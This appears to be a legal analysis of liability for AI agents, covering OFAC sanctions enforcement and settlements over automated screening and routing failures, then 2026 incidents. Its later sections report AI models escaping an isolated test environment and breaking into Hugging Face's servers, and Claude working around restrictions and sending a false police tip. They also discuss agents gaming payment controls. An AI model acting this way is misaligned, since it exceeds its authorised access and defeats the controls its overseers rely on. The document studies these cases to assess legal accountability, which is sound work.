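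Trials cover only the situations that the bank thought to include, so its argument is much stronger if it also blocked the forbidden routes in software, tested that block, and limited what the agent could do, and the agent still got around these controls. This would resemble an employee forging a second signature to defeat a sound control. OFAC's 2009 answer still gives the bank no guaranteed defense, but the bank would have good grounds to ask for a letter instead of a penalty.

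### The 2019 compliance framework

The 2009 guidelines gave companies credit for a compliance program without explaining in much detail what a good one contained. OFAC provided that explanation in 2019 in *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments*, which names five essential components: management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. When OFAC settles a case, it can require the company to adopt elements of these components as part of the agreement.

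The framework also makes good compliance programs more valuable. A company with an effective program may get credit under Factor E, and further credit under Factor F if the program leads it to fix the problem. Where appropriate, OFAC may also consider the program when deciding whether a case is egregious, a decision in which the 2009 guidelines had not emphasized Factor E. Because finding a case egregious raises the base penalty so much, having the program considered at this stage may be the most valuable credit a deployer can get.

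No OFAC regulation requires a formal compliance program. But OFAC reports that the lack of one was a root cause of the violations in many penalty cases, and that it often treated this as an aggravating factor. A deployer without a program can therefore expect a larger penalty if its AI agent violates sanctions.

The framework's list of root causes also includes faulty screening software. Some companies failed to update their software when OFAC added names to its lists. Others left out identifying codes for blocked banks, or didn't allow for alternative spellings such as "Habana" for Havana. In these cases, the software failed to catch a transaction that a person or another system had started. An AI agent adds a problem because it chooses the transaction itself, and it may choose a route because the screening software doesn't stop it.

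Much of the framework nevertheless suits agents well. It calls on companies to choose and calibrate compliance software to match their risks, and to test it routinely. The testers should be independent of the activity they audit, so the team responsible for a payment agent's speed and cost figures would not also run its tests. After a bad result, the company should immediately put in place compensating controls, substitute safeguards that apply until it finds and fixes the root cause.

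Misoptimization may have no such cause to fix, so the bank might need to keep the substitute safeguard for as long as it uses the agent. If the bank's own trials showed the agent choosing blocked banks, the bank would also be on notice, and OFAC could reasonably call it reckless to launch the agent without further limits.

Training is the compliance component that fits AI agents least well. OFAC recommends training employees at least annually and using assessments to hold them accountable, which doesn't make much sense for an agent. The employees who write the agent's instructions and review its payments still need training, but for the agent itself the bank has to rely on testing and hard limits.

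OFAC's framework also expanded on its answer about rogue employees. It describes managers of foreign subsidiaries who dealt with sanctioned parties even though the US parent had a fairly robust compliance program, and who in some cases hid the dealings from compliance staff. OFAC said it would consider acting against the individuals as well as the companies, which gives employees a personal reason not to disobey their employer. An AI agent has no salary or career to lose, so its deployer can't rely on this deterrent and has to prevent violations by other means.

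### Ten years of exposure

In 2024 Congress extended the time limit for bringing a case over a sanctions violation from five years to ten. OFAC then lengthened its record-keeping requirement to match. According to Willkie's *OFAC amends Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025), OFAC considered three comments on the change and made no revisions.

The longer, ten-year period affects what a company needs to do to prove that it was careful, but not the role of fault. The bank may have replaced its agent many times before OFAC asks about an old payment, and the developer may no longer offer the model. To get credit for its precautions, the bank would need to show which model it was using, what instructions and permissions the agent had, and how the agent had performed in trials. OFAC's record-keeping rule covers transactions, and a bank that kept only those records could prove what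 its agent paid but not how well it had controlled the agent.

When OFAC considers a company's record under the guidelines, it generally uses a shorter period, the five years before the transaction in question. A violation from eight years ago can therefore still lead to a penalty, even though the company's earlier history may no longer count against it.

### Did the 2026 regulations change anything?

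In September 2026 OFAC published the Sanctions Penalties Regulations, a new Part 505 of its rules. The regulations mostly reorganize existing rules. OFAC's announcement, which the sanctions blog Mr. Sanctions' *September 24, 2026* (2026) reproduces, describes a consolidation of "previously existing information" about procedures and penalties. Until then, each sanctions program had its own section on penalties. Treasury's *§ 526.701*, one of these sections as it stood in February 2026, applied the penalties in the 1977 statute to violations of that program's rules.

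Mr. Sanctions' *Burning Question* (2026), a second post on the blog, compares the new and old rules. It reports that OFAC expressly left penalty amounts and enforcement standards unchanged, and that the General Factors and the method of calculating penalties remain in the 2009 guidelines, to which Part 505 refers. The AI model Claude wrote the comparison, so some caution is needed, but it agrees with the announcement, and its maximum penalties match those in OFAC's January 2025 adjustment. A further rule, effective September 30, removed more than 100 duplicate subparts, according to the announcement in Mr. Sanctions' *September 29, 2026* (2026).

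Part 505 therefore changed where companies find the penalty procedure, but not the balance between strict liability and fault. A company has 30 days to respond to a proposed penalty. If OFAC imposes the penalty, the decision is final within the agency, and the company can challenge it only in federal court. Cases under the Trading with the Enemy Act, the older statute behind the Cuba embargo, follow a separate procedure. In those cases, the company can have a hearing before an administrative law judge, and the maximum penalty is $111,308 per violation.

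### The United Kingdom drops its knowledge requirement

The United States had strict liability first and then worked out how fault should affect the penalty. The United Kingdom required fault for civil penalties until 2022. Under the Policing and Crime Act 2017, the Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) could impose a civil penalty only if the company had broken a sanctions rule and had known, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that it was doing so. The Economic Crime (Transparency and Enforcement) Act 2022 removed the second condition for violations on or after June 15, 2022. Criminal offenses still require knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect.

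The old test required only reasonable cause to suspect, so it was easier to meet than an intent standard. In the payment example, OFSI would have needed to show that the bank had reason to suspect its agent's dealings, such as an alert or a suspicious pattern in its records. After the change, OFSI would only need to show that the bank came under UK law and that the forbidden payments took place. The bank's knowledge and precautions would still matter when OFSI decided how to respond.

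Enforcement figures are a poor way to tell whether the British change to strict liability improved compliance. OFSI had already imposed penalties under the old standard, from £5,000 on Raphaels Bank in 2019 to about £20.5 million on Standard Chartered in 2020, so the fault requirement had not ruled out large penalties. Penalties imposed after the change may also concern conduct from before it. OFSI fined the former Moscow office of the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills £465,000 in March 2025 for payments made in May 2022, a few weeks before the standard changed.

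The timing makes any comparison even harder. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led the UK to sanction far more people and companies, which created many more opportunities to break the rules. The 2022 Act also allowed OFSI to publicize violations without imposing a fine, so some cases that might have led to small penalties could be publicized instead.

Even without these complications, a count of penalties would not measure how often companies broke the rules. Strict liability makes violations easier to prove, which should increase the number of penalties, but if it also makes companies more careful, there will be fewer violations to penalize. The number of penalties could therefore rise, fall or stay the same while compliance improved. To measure the effect on compliance, researchers would need an estimate of all violations before and after June 2022, including those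 OFSI never discovered, and preferably a group of similar companies whose legal standard had not changed.

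## What happened when automated systems broke sanctions rules?

Penalty counts are a poor measure of compliance, but individual settlements show how OFAC applies its guidelines when software lets a forbidden transaction through without any employee intending it. Apple, Amazon and Bank of America have all settled such cases since 2019. Apple's and Amazon's screening software failed to recognize blocked customers. Bank of America's did too, but most of the bank's violations involved software that chose which banks a payment would pass through, as the agent in the payment example does.

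### Apple and "SIS DOO"

In November 2019 Apple agreed to pay $466,912 for dealing with SIS, a Slovenian software company that sold apps in Apple's App Store. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), the agency blocked SIS and its majority owner, Savo Stjepanovic, on February 24, 2015, under its program against foreign drug traffickers. Apple ran the new names through its screening tool the same day, as its procedures required, but the tool found no match.

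Apple's records listed the company as "SIS DOO", while OFAC's list had "SIS d.o.o.", which ends with the Slovenian abbreviation for a limited liability company. Apple later attributed the failure to this difference. But the address in its records matched the one on OFAC's list. Apple also had Stjepanovic's full name, because he was an administrator of the SIS account, but it screened only the people listed as developers.

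In April 2015, Apple let SIS transfer some of its apps to a company formed a few days after the sanctions. In September, SIS transferred the rest to another company, whose owner replaced the bank details on the SIS account with his own. No Apple employee reviewed these changes, and Apple did no further screening.

Apple finally spotted SIS in February 2017, after it had improved its screening tool. It immediately stopped paying the SIS account but kept paying the company that had received the first batch of apps. The violations ended in May 2017, after a little over 26 months and 47 payments. OFAC valued them at $1,152,868, the amount Apple had collected from customers who downloaded the apps. (It says Apple collected this over 54 months, about twice as long as the violations lasted, and doesn't explain the difference.)

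Apple had disclosed the violations itself and OFAC considered the case non-egregious, so the base penalty was half the value of the transactions, or $576,434. The statutory maximum was $74,331,860. OFAC counted three things against Apple: its conduct showed "reckless disregard" for sanctions requirements, its payments greatly benefited SIS, and it was a large and sophisticated company. OFAC also criticized Apple for being slow to stop the last three violations. In Apple's favor, the payments were tiny compared with its total business, it had no recent sanctions record, and it answered OFAC's questions promptly. The settlement was 19% below the base penalty.

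OFAC found Apple reckless because of the number of violations, how long they lasted and the "multiple points of failure" in the company's compliance program. It did not point to an employee who had made a reckless decision. A company that deploys an AI agent could be reckless in the same way if each of its limits on the agent had a gap and nobody checked how the gaps combined.

### Amazon and "Yalta, Krimea"

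Amazon's violations lasted much longer, from November 2011 to October 2018, but were worth only about $269,000. They were mostly small retail orders. In July 2020 the company settled for $134,523. OFAC (2020) found that the main cause was automated screening that did not fully analyze the customer and order data Amazon already had.

Some of the failures involved alternative spellings. The screening did not flag an address in "Yalta, Krimea", although Yalta is a city in Crimea, which was under US sanctions, and "Krimea" is a common variant. It also did not flag orders for Iranian embassies in other countries. It is harder to excuse the several hundred instances in which the software missed correctly spelled names and addresses of blocked persons.

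Another group of violations came from late reports. OFAC had let companies wind down their business in Crimea until February 1, 2015, provided that they reported the transactions. Amazon reported 245 on time and another 362 long after the deadline. Because of the delay, OFAC's permission no longer covered those 362, and transactions that would have been lawful became apparent violations. The same could happen if an AI agent correctly finds that a permission covers a transaction and completes it, but no one files the report the permission depends on.

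OFAC decided that Amazon had failed to exercise due caution or care. Other aggravating factors were Amazon's size and sophistication, and its sale of personal security products to people at the Iranian embassies in Tokyo and Brussels. In its favor, Amazon had no recent record, investigated without waiting for a subpoena, disclosed what it found, gave OFAC well-organized data and signed tolling agreements. It also hired more compliance staff and had its screening systems reviewed. The settlement still equaled the base penalty, which was half the value of the transactions.

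Because the statutory maximum applies to each order separately, it came to $1,038,206,212, or more than 3,800 times the value of the orders.

### Bank of America's routing engine

In October 2026 Bank of America agreed to pay $11,662,930 to settle 475 apparent violations, worth $14,834,082, that took place between September 2021 and April 2025. The fullest account is Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Bank of America заплатит $11,7 млн за обход санкций против России* (2026) draws on OFAC's release and gives the same main figures.

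In May 2021 the bank automated the routing of its cross-border payments. Its payment engine selected each payment's intermediary banks from an outside vendor's directory. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, OFAC blocked a number of Russian banks, but some of them remained in the directory and the engine kept selecting them. The bank discovered this in March 2022.

A sanctions filter checked each payment after its route had been set, and it should have stopped these payments. Mr. Sanctions gives three main reasons why some got through:

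- The bank had not yet added newly blocked banks to the filter.
- Analysts mistook genuine alerts for false positives, meaning harmless matches, and approved the payments.
- An "alert suppression rule" automatically released a payment if its alert exactly matched one that an analyst had already cleared as a false positive.

The suppression rule made an analyst's mistake much more serious, because if the analyst wrongly cleared one alert, the software could release later payments with the same details without showing them to anyone. Banks use rules like this because analysts would otherwise have to review the same harmless match again and again.

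The bank tried several fixes, and in January 2023 it began automatically removing blocked banks from the engine's directory. In total, 403 payments worth $14,340,100 went through 35 blocked banks, 32 of which were under the Russia sanctions. The last payment was in March 2025. Customers and employees could also name intermediary banks themselves, which may be why some payments got through after the bank cleaned up the directory.

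The other 72 violations were worth about $494,000 and had several causes. The customer screening system gave low or medium priority to some alerts even when a customer's name and date of birth exactly matched those of a blocked person. Three such customers made 31 transactions, and the bank took six months to correct the fault after someone identified it. In 2023 a vendor employee's error left the bank's copy of the blocked list out of date for five weeks, and six forbidden payments went through. In February 2025 a technical problem kept one day's additions to the list out of the filter, and the bank processed 26 payments for a blocked ship management company that day.

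Some of the faults were purely human. Staff misunderstood the rules and let a business owner move $189,869 out of two restricted accounts, but compliance staff blocked the money before the owner could use it. In another case, an analyst dismissed an alert about a blocked customer who owned a business with an account at the bank. The bank later rescreened all its customers, but this produced more alerts than it could handle, and it recognized the problem only 14 months after the sanctions took effect. By then, the business had made six transactions worth $340 in total.

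OFAC was particularly unhappy with the bank's investigation. The bank told OFAC more than once that it was looking into the routing problem, but it ran only one narrow search of past transactions for violations. It did not find the full extent of the problem until OFAC sent it a subpoena in January 2025. A few weeks earlier, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had ordered the bank to correct deficiencies, including some in its sanctions compliance program (OCC, 2024). OFAC said that the bank was slow to hand over information and, according to Kommersant, that it had repeatedly received warnings about similar problems.

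The bank received no penalty reduction for cooperation or for its fixes. Its disclosures earned credit for only 62 of the 475 violations.

The settlement was a small part of the bank's penalties. On the same day, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering office, FinCEN, imposed a $1.2 billion penalty, which includes credit for a $750 million penalty from the OCC, according to TRACE International's *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration's Anti-Corruption Priorities*. The bank admitted willful violations in the FinCEN case, including a failure to report over $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time (*Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions*, 2026). FinCEN's penalty was about 100 times OFAC's. The two cases involved very different amounts of money, so the gap doesn't show how much willfulness added to the penalty, but the sanctions penalty was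 probably not the bank managers' main worry.

### What moved the penalties

| | Apple (2019) | Amazon (2020) | Bank of America (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of violations | 26 months | Nearly 7 years | 3 years and 7 months |
| Transaction value | $1,152,868 | About $269,000 | $14,834,082 |
| Self-disclosed | Yes | Yes | 62 of 475 violations |
| Base penalty | $576,434 | $134,523 | $11,662,930 |
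| Settlement | $466,912 | $134,523 | $11,662,930 |
| Settlement ÷ value | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Most of the difference between these ratios comes from self-disclosure. Apple and Amazon disclosed their own violations, so their penalties started at half the transaction value. If Bank of America had disclosed everything in time, its base penalty would have been at most about $7.4 million, so not doing so cost it at least $4.2 million. Even without disclosing more, the bank could have saved between $2.9 million and $4.7 million if OFAC had applied the usual 25% to 40% reduction for substantial cooperation to its whole penalty.

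The bank paid 0.79 times the value of the payments, although the schedule for undisclosed violations generally sets a penalty at least as large as the transaction. That penalty stops rising at $377,700, so either some payments were above that limit, some of the 62 disclosed violations were large, or both.

When a company's agent makes many small transactions, self-disclosure can reduce the base penalty by far more than these ratios suggest. Suppose Amazon's $269,000 came from 3,000 orders of about $90 each, which is roughly consistent with the statutory maximum. If Amazon had not disclosed them, each order would have carried a base penalty of $1,000, for a total of $3 million, or 11 times the value of the orders. Self-disclosure would then have reduced the base penalty by more than 95%.

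The companies' fault explains the ratios less well. OFAC called Apple's conduct reckless, while it said only that Amazon had failed to exercise due caution or care. Amazon had a longer list of mitigating factors, yet OFAC reduced Apple's penalty by 19% and did not reduce Amazon's. OFAC may have had good reasons, such as the embassy orders or Amazon's missed reports, but it did not publish the weight it gave each factor.

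OFAC was not obviously harsher or more lenient when software was involved. Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026) reports a settlement with IMG Academy, a Florida school that dealt with two blocked individuals over tuition and other payments, with no mention of an automated system. The school had not disclosed its 89 violations, and like Bank of America it paid the unadjusted schedule amount. Its total was $1,720,000, or about $19,000 per violation, compared with about $25,000 for the bank. In the school's case, however, OFAC did not adjust the amount because the aggravating and mitigating factors offset each other.

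### Knowledge of a fault

The most important decision in all three cases was that the violations were not egregious. If they had been found egregious, the base penalty would have risen to about $37 million for Apple and about $519 million for Amazon, even with self-disclosure. Bank of America's would have been at least $168 million. Recklessness weighs heavily in that decision, but Apple's "reckless disregard" did not make its case egregious.

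An earlier Bank of America case suggests that it matters a great deal whether staff know about a fault. The bank paid $16,562,700 over a faulty screening filter, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for July 24, 2014* (2014). In the settlement agreement, OFAC treated the violations before October 6, 2006 as non-egregious and those from that day on as egregious. It had no evidence that any employee or manager knew of the fault before that day. The fault was the same in both periods, but in the second the bank knew about it and left it in place for more than two years.

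The bank in that case had also made disclosures to OFAC, but it received no self-disclosure credit because OFAC already knew of substantially similar violations. The bank in the payment example could lose its credit under the same rule.

The 2026 case was not found egregious, unlike the earlier one, even though the bank had known since March 2022 that its directory contained blocked banks and that it had processed payments through them. In the 2026 case, the bank screened the payments throughout, tried several fixes and had an automated one in place within ten months, whereas in the earlier case it had left a known fault alone. If these differences explain the decision, a deployer that learns its agent has used a blocked bank gains a lot by acting quickly, even if its first fixes don't fully work. But two cases involving one bank are weak evidence for that rule.

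OFAC will therefore probably ask when someone at the deploying company first learned of the agent's behavior. An engineer's bug report or a customer's complaint could establish that date.

### How close is a routing engine to an AI agent?

None of the three companies escaped a penalty by blaming its software or a vendor. Apple's explanation about upper and lower case identified the cause but was not a defense. OFAC charged Bank of America over payments through blocked banks in a vendor's directory, and over six payments caused by a vendor's mistake. A deployer should likewise not expect to escape a penalty by blaming its AI model.

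Most of the faults are poor analogies for misoptimization, because Apple's tool and Amazon's screening were filters that failed to stop transactions other people had started. An engineer could fix the "SIS DOO" error by making the tool ignore punctuation and capital letters, and OFAC reports that Apple reconfigured its tool to handle differences in spelling, capitalization and company suffixes.

Bank of America's routing engine is much closer to an agent. Its task was to find a path for a payment, and it picked one that went through a forbidden bank. This could happen without the customer or Bank of America wanting that bank involved. A week before the settlement, PYMNTS's *OFAC Warning Shows CFOs Sanctions Risk Can Hide in the Payment Route* (2026) described new Treasury guidance about blocked banks in payment chains, including banks that the paying company had never chosen.

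But the engine picked banks from a directory, so it could not choose a blocked bank once that bank was removed. An AI agent that can search the web, write to other banks or set up a new account is not limited to a fixed list. If the bank blocks one cheap route, the agent may find another through a subsidiary or a newly formed company, just as SIS's apps ended up with a company formed days after the sanctions. The engine also could not recognize that a route was illegal. Lee and colleagues found agents that restated a rule in their reasoning and broke it anyway, and OFAC has not published a settlement involving that kind of behavior.

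The case is more directly useful as a test of the limits a deployer might put on an agent, because the bank already had several of them:

- **Human approval** failed when analysts cleared genuine alerts. The bank's later rescreening also produced more alerts than its staff could review. An agent that proposes thousands of routes a day could overwhelm its reviewers in the same way.
- **Hard prohibitions** worked only for the names already in the filter. When one day's additions failed to load, 26 payments got through. A deployer could have its software stop all payments if the latest list has not loaded, at the cost of delaying lawful ones.
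- **Remembered approvals** spread one analyst's error to later payments. If an employee approves a new intermediary for an agent, the approval should expire when the blocked list changes.

These failures happened with software that had no tendency to look for a way around the controls, so they would be just as dangerous with a much better-behaved agent. An agent that did look for a way around the controls could turn an occasional failure into one it used regularly. If a payment were more likely to get through when it resembled one an analyst had already cleared, an agent that learned from its results might make its payments look like that.

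### Would another standard have changed the outcome?

Under an intent standard, Amazon would not have been liable, because nothing OFAC published suggests that anyone there knew about the forbidden orders when the company accepted them. Apple would have been liable for at most the three violations that came after it identified SIS. Bank of America might have been liable for some of the payments after March 2022, when it knew about the directory, but the government would have had to show what the bank knew about those particular payments or intended by them.

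A negligence standard would probably have covered much more. OFAC found carelessness or worse at Apple and Amazon, and Bank of America's slow investigation looks careless too. For these companies, strict liability mainly changed what OFAC had to prove. OFAC did not need experts to argue over how a reasonable company would have configured its name-matching software, or whether ten months was too long to fix a directory.

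Strict liability made the clearest difference for violations that even a careful company might have committed. Some of Bank of America's payments went through shortly after OFAC had blocked the receiving or intermediary bank, before the filter was up to date. The failure to load one day's additions to the filter in February 2025 may be another example. The bank activated the full update within a week, ran a lookback and disclosed the payments. Under a negligence standard, it might have owed nothing for them. Under OFAC's rules it owed half their value, or about $73,000 for 26 payments worth $146,543. That is a small amount for a fault the bank found and reported, but it still gives the bank a reason to prevent similar faults.

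### What settlements cannot show

OFAC normally keeps cautionary letters and decisions to take no action private, so the three cases don't establish that every company pays when its software breaks sanctions rules. A company that tested its software well, found a rare fault and reported it immediately might receive a cautionary letter, and nobody outside would learn how OFAC had treated it. The published cases are few (the law firm Paul, Weiss counted 14 enforcement actions in 2025) and probably overrepresent companies with serious failings, so they are a poor guide to how much credit excellent compliance earns.

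The facts in a settlement also warrant some caution, because no court tests the evidence and the technical explanation may come largely from the company. For example, Apple's account of the mismatch is plausible but doesn't explain why nobody noticed the matching address.

Settlements do not show how many violations the threat of a penalty prevented. If a bank tests its routing software before launch and removes a blocked bank from the directory, it has no violation to report, and OFAC has no case to publish. The companies that responded best to strict liability are thus the least likely to appear in published settlements. Apple improved its screening tool before it discovered the SIS account, as one would hope strict liability would encourage companies to do, but OFAC's description of the case does not show whether fear of a penalty influenced that decision.

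Companies' behavior after a settlement is only slightly better evidence. Apple introduced an annual review of its screening tool's logic, and Amazon promised more automated controls and more frequent compliance reviews. These measures cost money, and the companies took them on during or after an enforcement case. But OFAC did not publish how many blocked names the improved tools caught or missed. Bank of America paid a penalty for a filter fault in 2014 and had new filter problems within eight years. The penalty did not prevent every later problem, though there might have been many more without it.

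Regulators could get better evidence by testing companies directly. They could run the same invented customers and payment routes, including misspelled names and newly blocked banks, through many companies' systems, then repeat the test after the liability standard or penalties change. For AI agents, the test could include a route through a blocked bank that is faster and cheaper than the permitted one. The results would show how often the agents took the forbidden route and how often the deployers' limits stopped them, including at companies that had never had a violation.

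## How do intent and negligence standards deal with harm that no person chose?

OFAC could penalize Apple, Amazon and Bank of America without proving what anyone there knew or intended. US computer-crime law, by contrast, generally requires proof of intent, and a person who sues over an accident generally has to prove negligence. Both standards proved hard to apply in 2026, when AI agents did several harmful things that nobody had told them to do.

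### Break-ins and a false police tip

In July 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could hack. It had deliberately left its usual safeguards off to measure the most they could do. The models escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, inferred that the AI company Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into its servers to get them. This was misoptimization, since OpenAI wanted the models to solve the test without attacking another company. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, so it was clear which company was responsible for the agents.

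*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) recounts that the models took about 17,000 actions in under two days. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI identified its models as the cause five days later. Anthropic then reviewed its records and found that, during tests, its models had broken into three other organizations, two of which had not noticed.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a wider set of incidents in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip ended up in spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for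 all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

### Why the hacking law is hard to apply

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Cohen and colleagues identify four offenses that might fit the break-ins:

- intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information
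- accessing a computer without authorization and with intent to defraud
- knowingly sending code that intentionally causes damage
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and recklessly causing damage

If an employee had done what the models did, the first offense would easily apply. But nobody at OpenAI told the models to enter Hugging Face's servers. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, said that even if an agent does something intentionally, it will be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies" (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

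The fourth offense looks more promising because it requires only recklessness about the damage. Cohen and colleagues argue that a company could be reckless if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, disables the model's safeguards and leaves it with even a restricted internet connection. They may be right about the damage, but the government would still have to prove that someone intended the access.

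The two cases that Cohen and colleagues cite don't fill this gap, because in both the defendant intended the access but not the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student who wrote a self-copying program to enter computers without permission. The program spread through university, government and military computers and did far more damage than he had expected. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), Porsche deliberately sent a remote software update that caused damage it had not intended. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI also intended hacking and that its models only chose the wrong target. No court has ruled on that argument, and it wouldn't work against the bank in the payment example, which ordered only lawful transfers.

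In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had stopped the AI company Perplexity from letting its shopping agent into Amazon's store on customers' behalf. The court found that Amazon was unlikely to win. It held that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that this was the first appeals court ruling on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to such agents. If courts apply the same reasoning to companies, a company that deploys an agent will be the one that accesses whatever the agent visits. But those shoppers had sent the agent to Amazon on purpose, so the ruling doesn't make access intentional when an agent goes somewhere that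 nobody sent it.

A victim can also sue under the Act, but only over a violation of it, so the victim has to prove intent too. The same difficulty arises outside computer crime. In Pennsylvania, for example, making a false report to police is a crime only if the person making it knows the information is false. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the Philadelphia tip when Claude sent it.

### Could nobody be liable?

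Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns in Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable under current law. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would be liable, Weil wrote in an opinion piece quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but that rule requires an employee who has committed a wrong, and an AI agent is not a legal person who can commit one. This gap matters more because the Trump administration is relying on the threat of lawsuits, instead of new rules, to keep AI companies careful.

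One answer to Weil is that a company is reckless if it knowingly ignores a risk, and recklessness can be enough for liability. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents".

How much this helps depends on what recklessness means. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told eNCA that a company would have to "be substantially certain the crime would occur" and build or prompt the system anyway. That test is very demanding and close to what criminal lawyers usually call knowledge. Criminal law more often defines recklessness as consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. OFAC's guidelines also count failing to use a minimal degree of caution. OpenAI's decision to test without its usual safeguards would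 look much worse under the last two definitions than under Calo's.

Even a broad definition of recklessness would not cover a company that never considered the risk, unless ignorance counted as reckless. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record a risk assessment before they remove any safeguard, because the record can be an effective defense. The advice is sensible, but the record would also prove that the company knew about the risk.

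Other lawyers think that courts could find intent without finding a person who had it. In the law firm Jones Walker's summary, the scholars Gervais and Nay argue that the problem disappears "once legal intent is understood functionally rather than metaphysically". Courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds, and this is a good reply to the view that intent must always be a mental event. But when courts attribute knowledge to a corporation, they normally take it from human employees, and here no employee had it. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that because AI agents lack intentions, the law should hold agents and the companies that use them to objective standards such as negligence or strict liability. That would be simpler than asking courts to construct an intention from an agent's logs.

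The gap also exists in Britain, where the hacking law dates from 1990. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether it should be an offense to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm online.

### What the authorities did

By late September the FBI had not announced an investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress that the bureau would focus on people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", Tucker reports. That focus would exclude all the companies that had disclosed break-ins. Hugging Face's chief executive said on July 31 that the company would not sue at that time.

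The states were more active. A coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued on November 16. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

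These claims avoid the intent gap because California does not have to prove that OpenAI wanted its models to hack anyone. The state focuses on what the company knew, promised and failed to do. In its complaint, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). This is the language of negligence, although California does not formally claim negligence.

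*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalties would be only about $200,000 per defendant. The court could count violations very differently, such as by the number of people OpenAI deceived. Still, the court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

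### Can a company blame its agent?

Courts have been unsympathetic to companies that describe their software as a separate actor. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that they could claim a bereavement discount after the flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The tribunal's decision does not bind other courts.

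*Moffatt* was an easy negligence case. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It didn't need an expert on language models, because it could compare the chatbot's answer with the correct policy on the airline's website. The harm was a refund of a known amount.

A German court reached a similar result in a case against Google in June 2026. Google had argued that users could check its AI search summaries and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and held Google liable because the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier, who supports the ruling, notes that tests earlier in 2026 found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries. If the ruling stands, a deployer in Germany will struggle to disown what its AI system publishes. But a summary appears on the company's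 page under its name, so it is easier to treat as the company's own act than a break-in the company tried to prevent is.

Under a California statute, AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't rely on the system's autonomy as a standalone defense (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*).

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), takes the same position. At an event in September 2026, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", and said that when AI companies had claimed to lose control of a system, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that no rule, statute or court decision yet supports this position. Ferguson's factual claim is also too broad, since agents sometimes break written instructions. But his position does not depend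 on that claim, because a company can be responsible for its software whether or not the software followed instructions.

These developments attribute an agent's act to a company, but a claimant under a negligence standard still has to prove that the company was careless. None of them imposes strict liability for everything an agent does.

### Four things to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: a duty of care owed by the defendant to the claimant, breach of that duty, causation, and damage. An AI agent complicates each of them.

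A bank plainly owes its own customers some duty of care in handling their money. Its duty to strangers affected by its agent is much less clear, especially if they lose only money. US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the two sides had no relationship. Moffatt was Air Canada's customer, but OpenAI's agents can affect companies that have never dealt with OpenAI.

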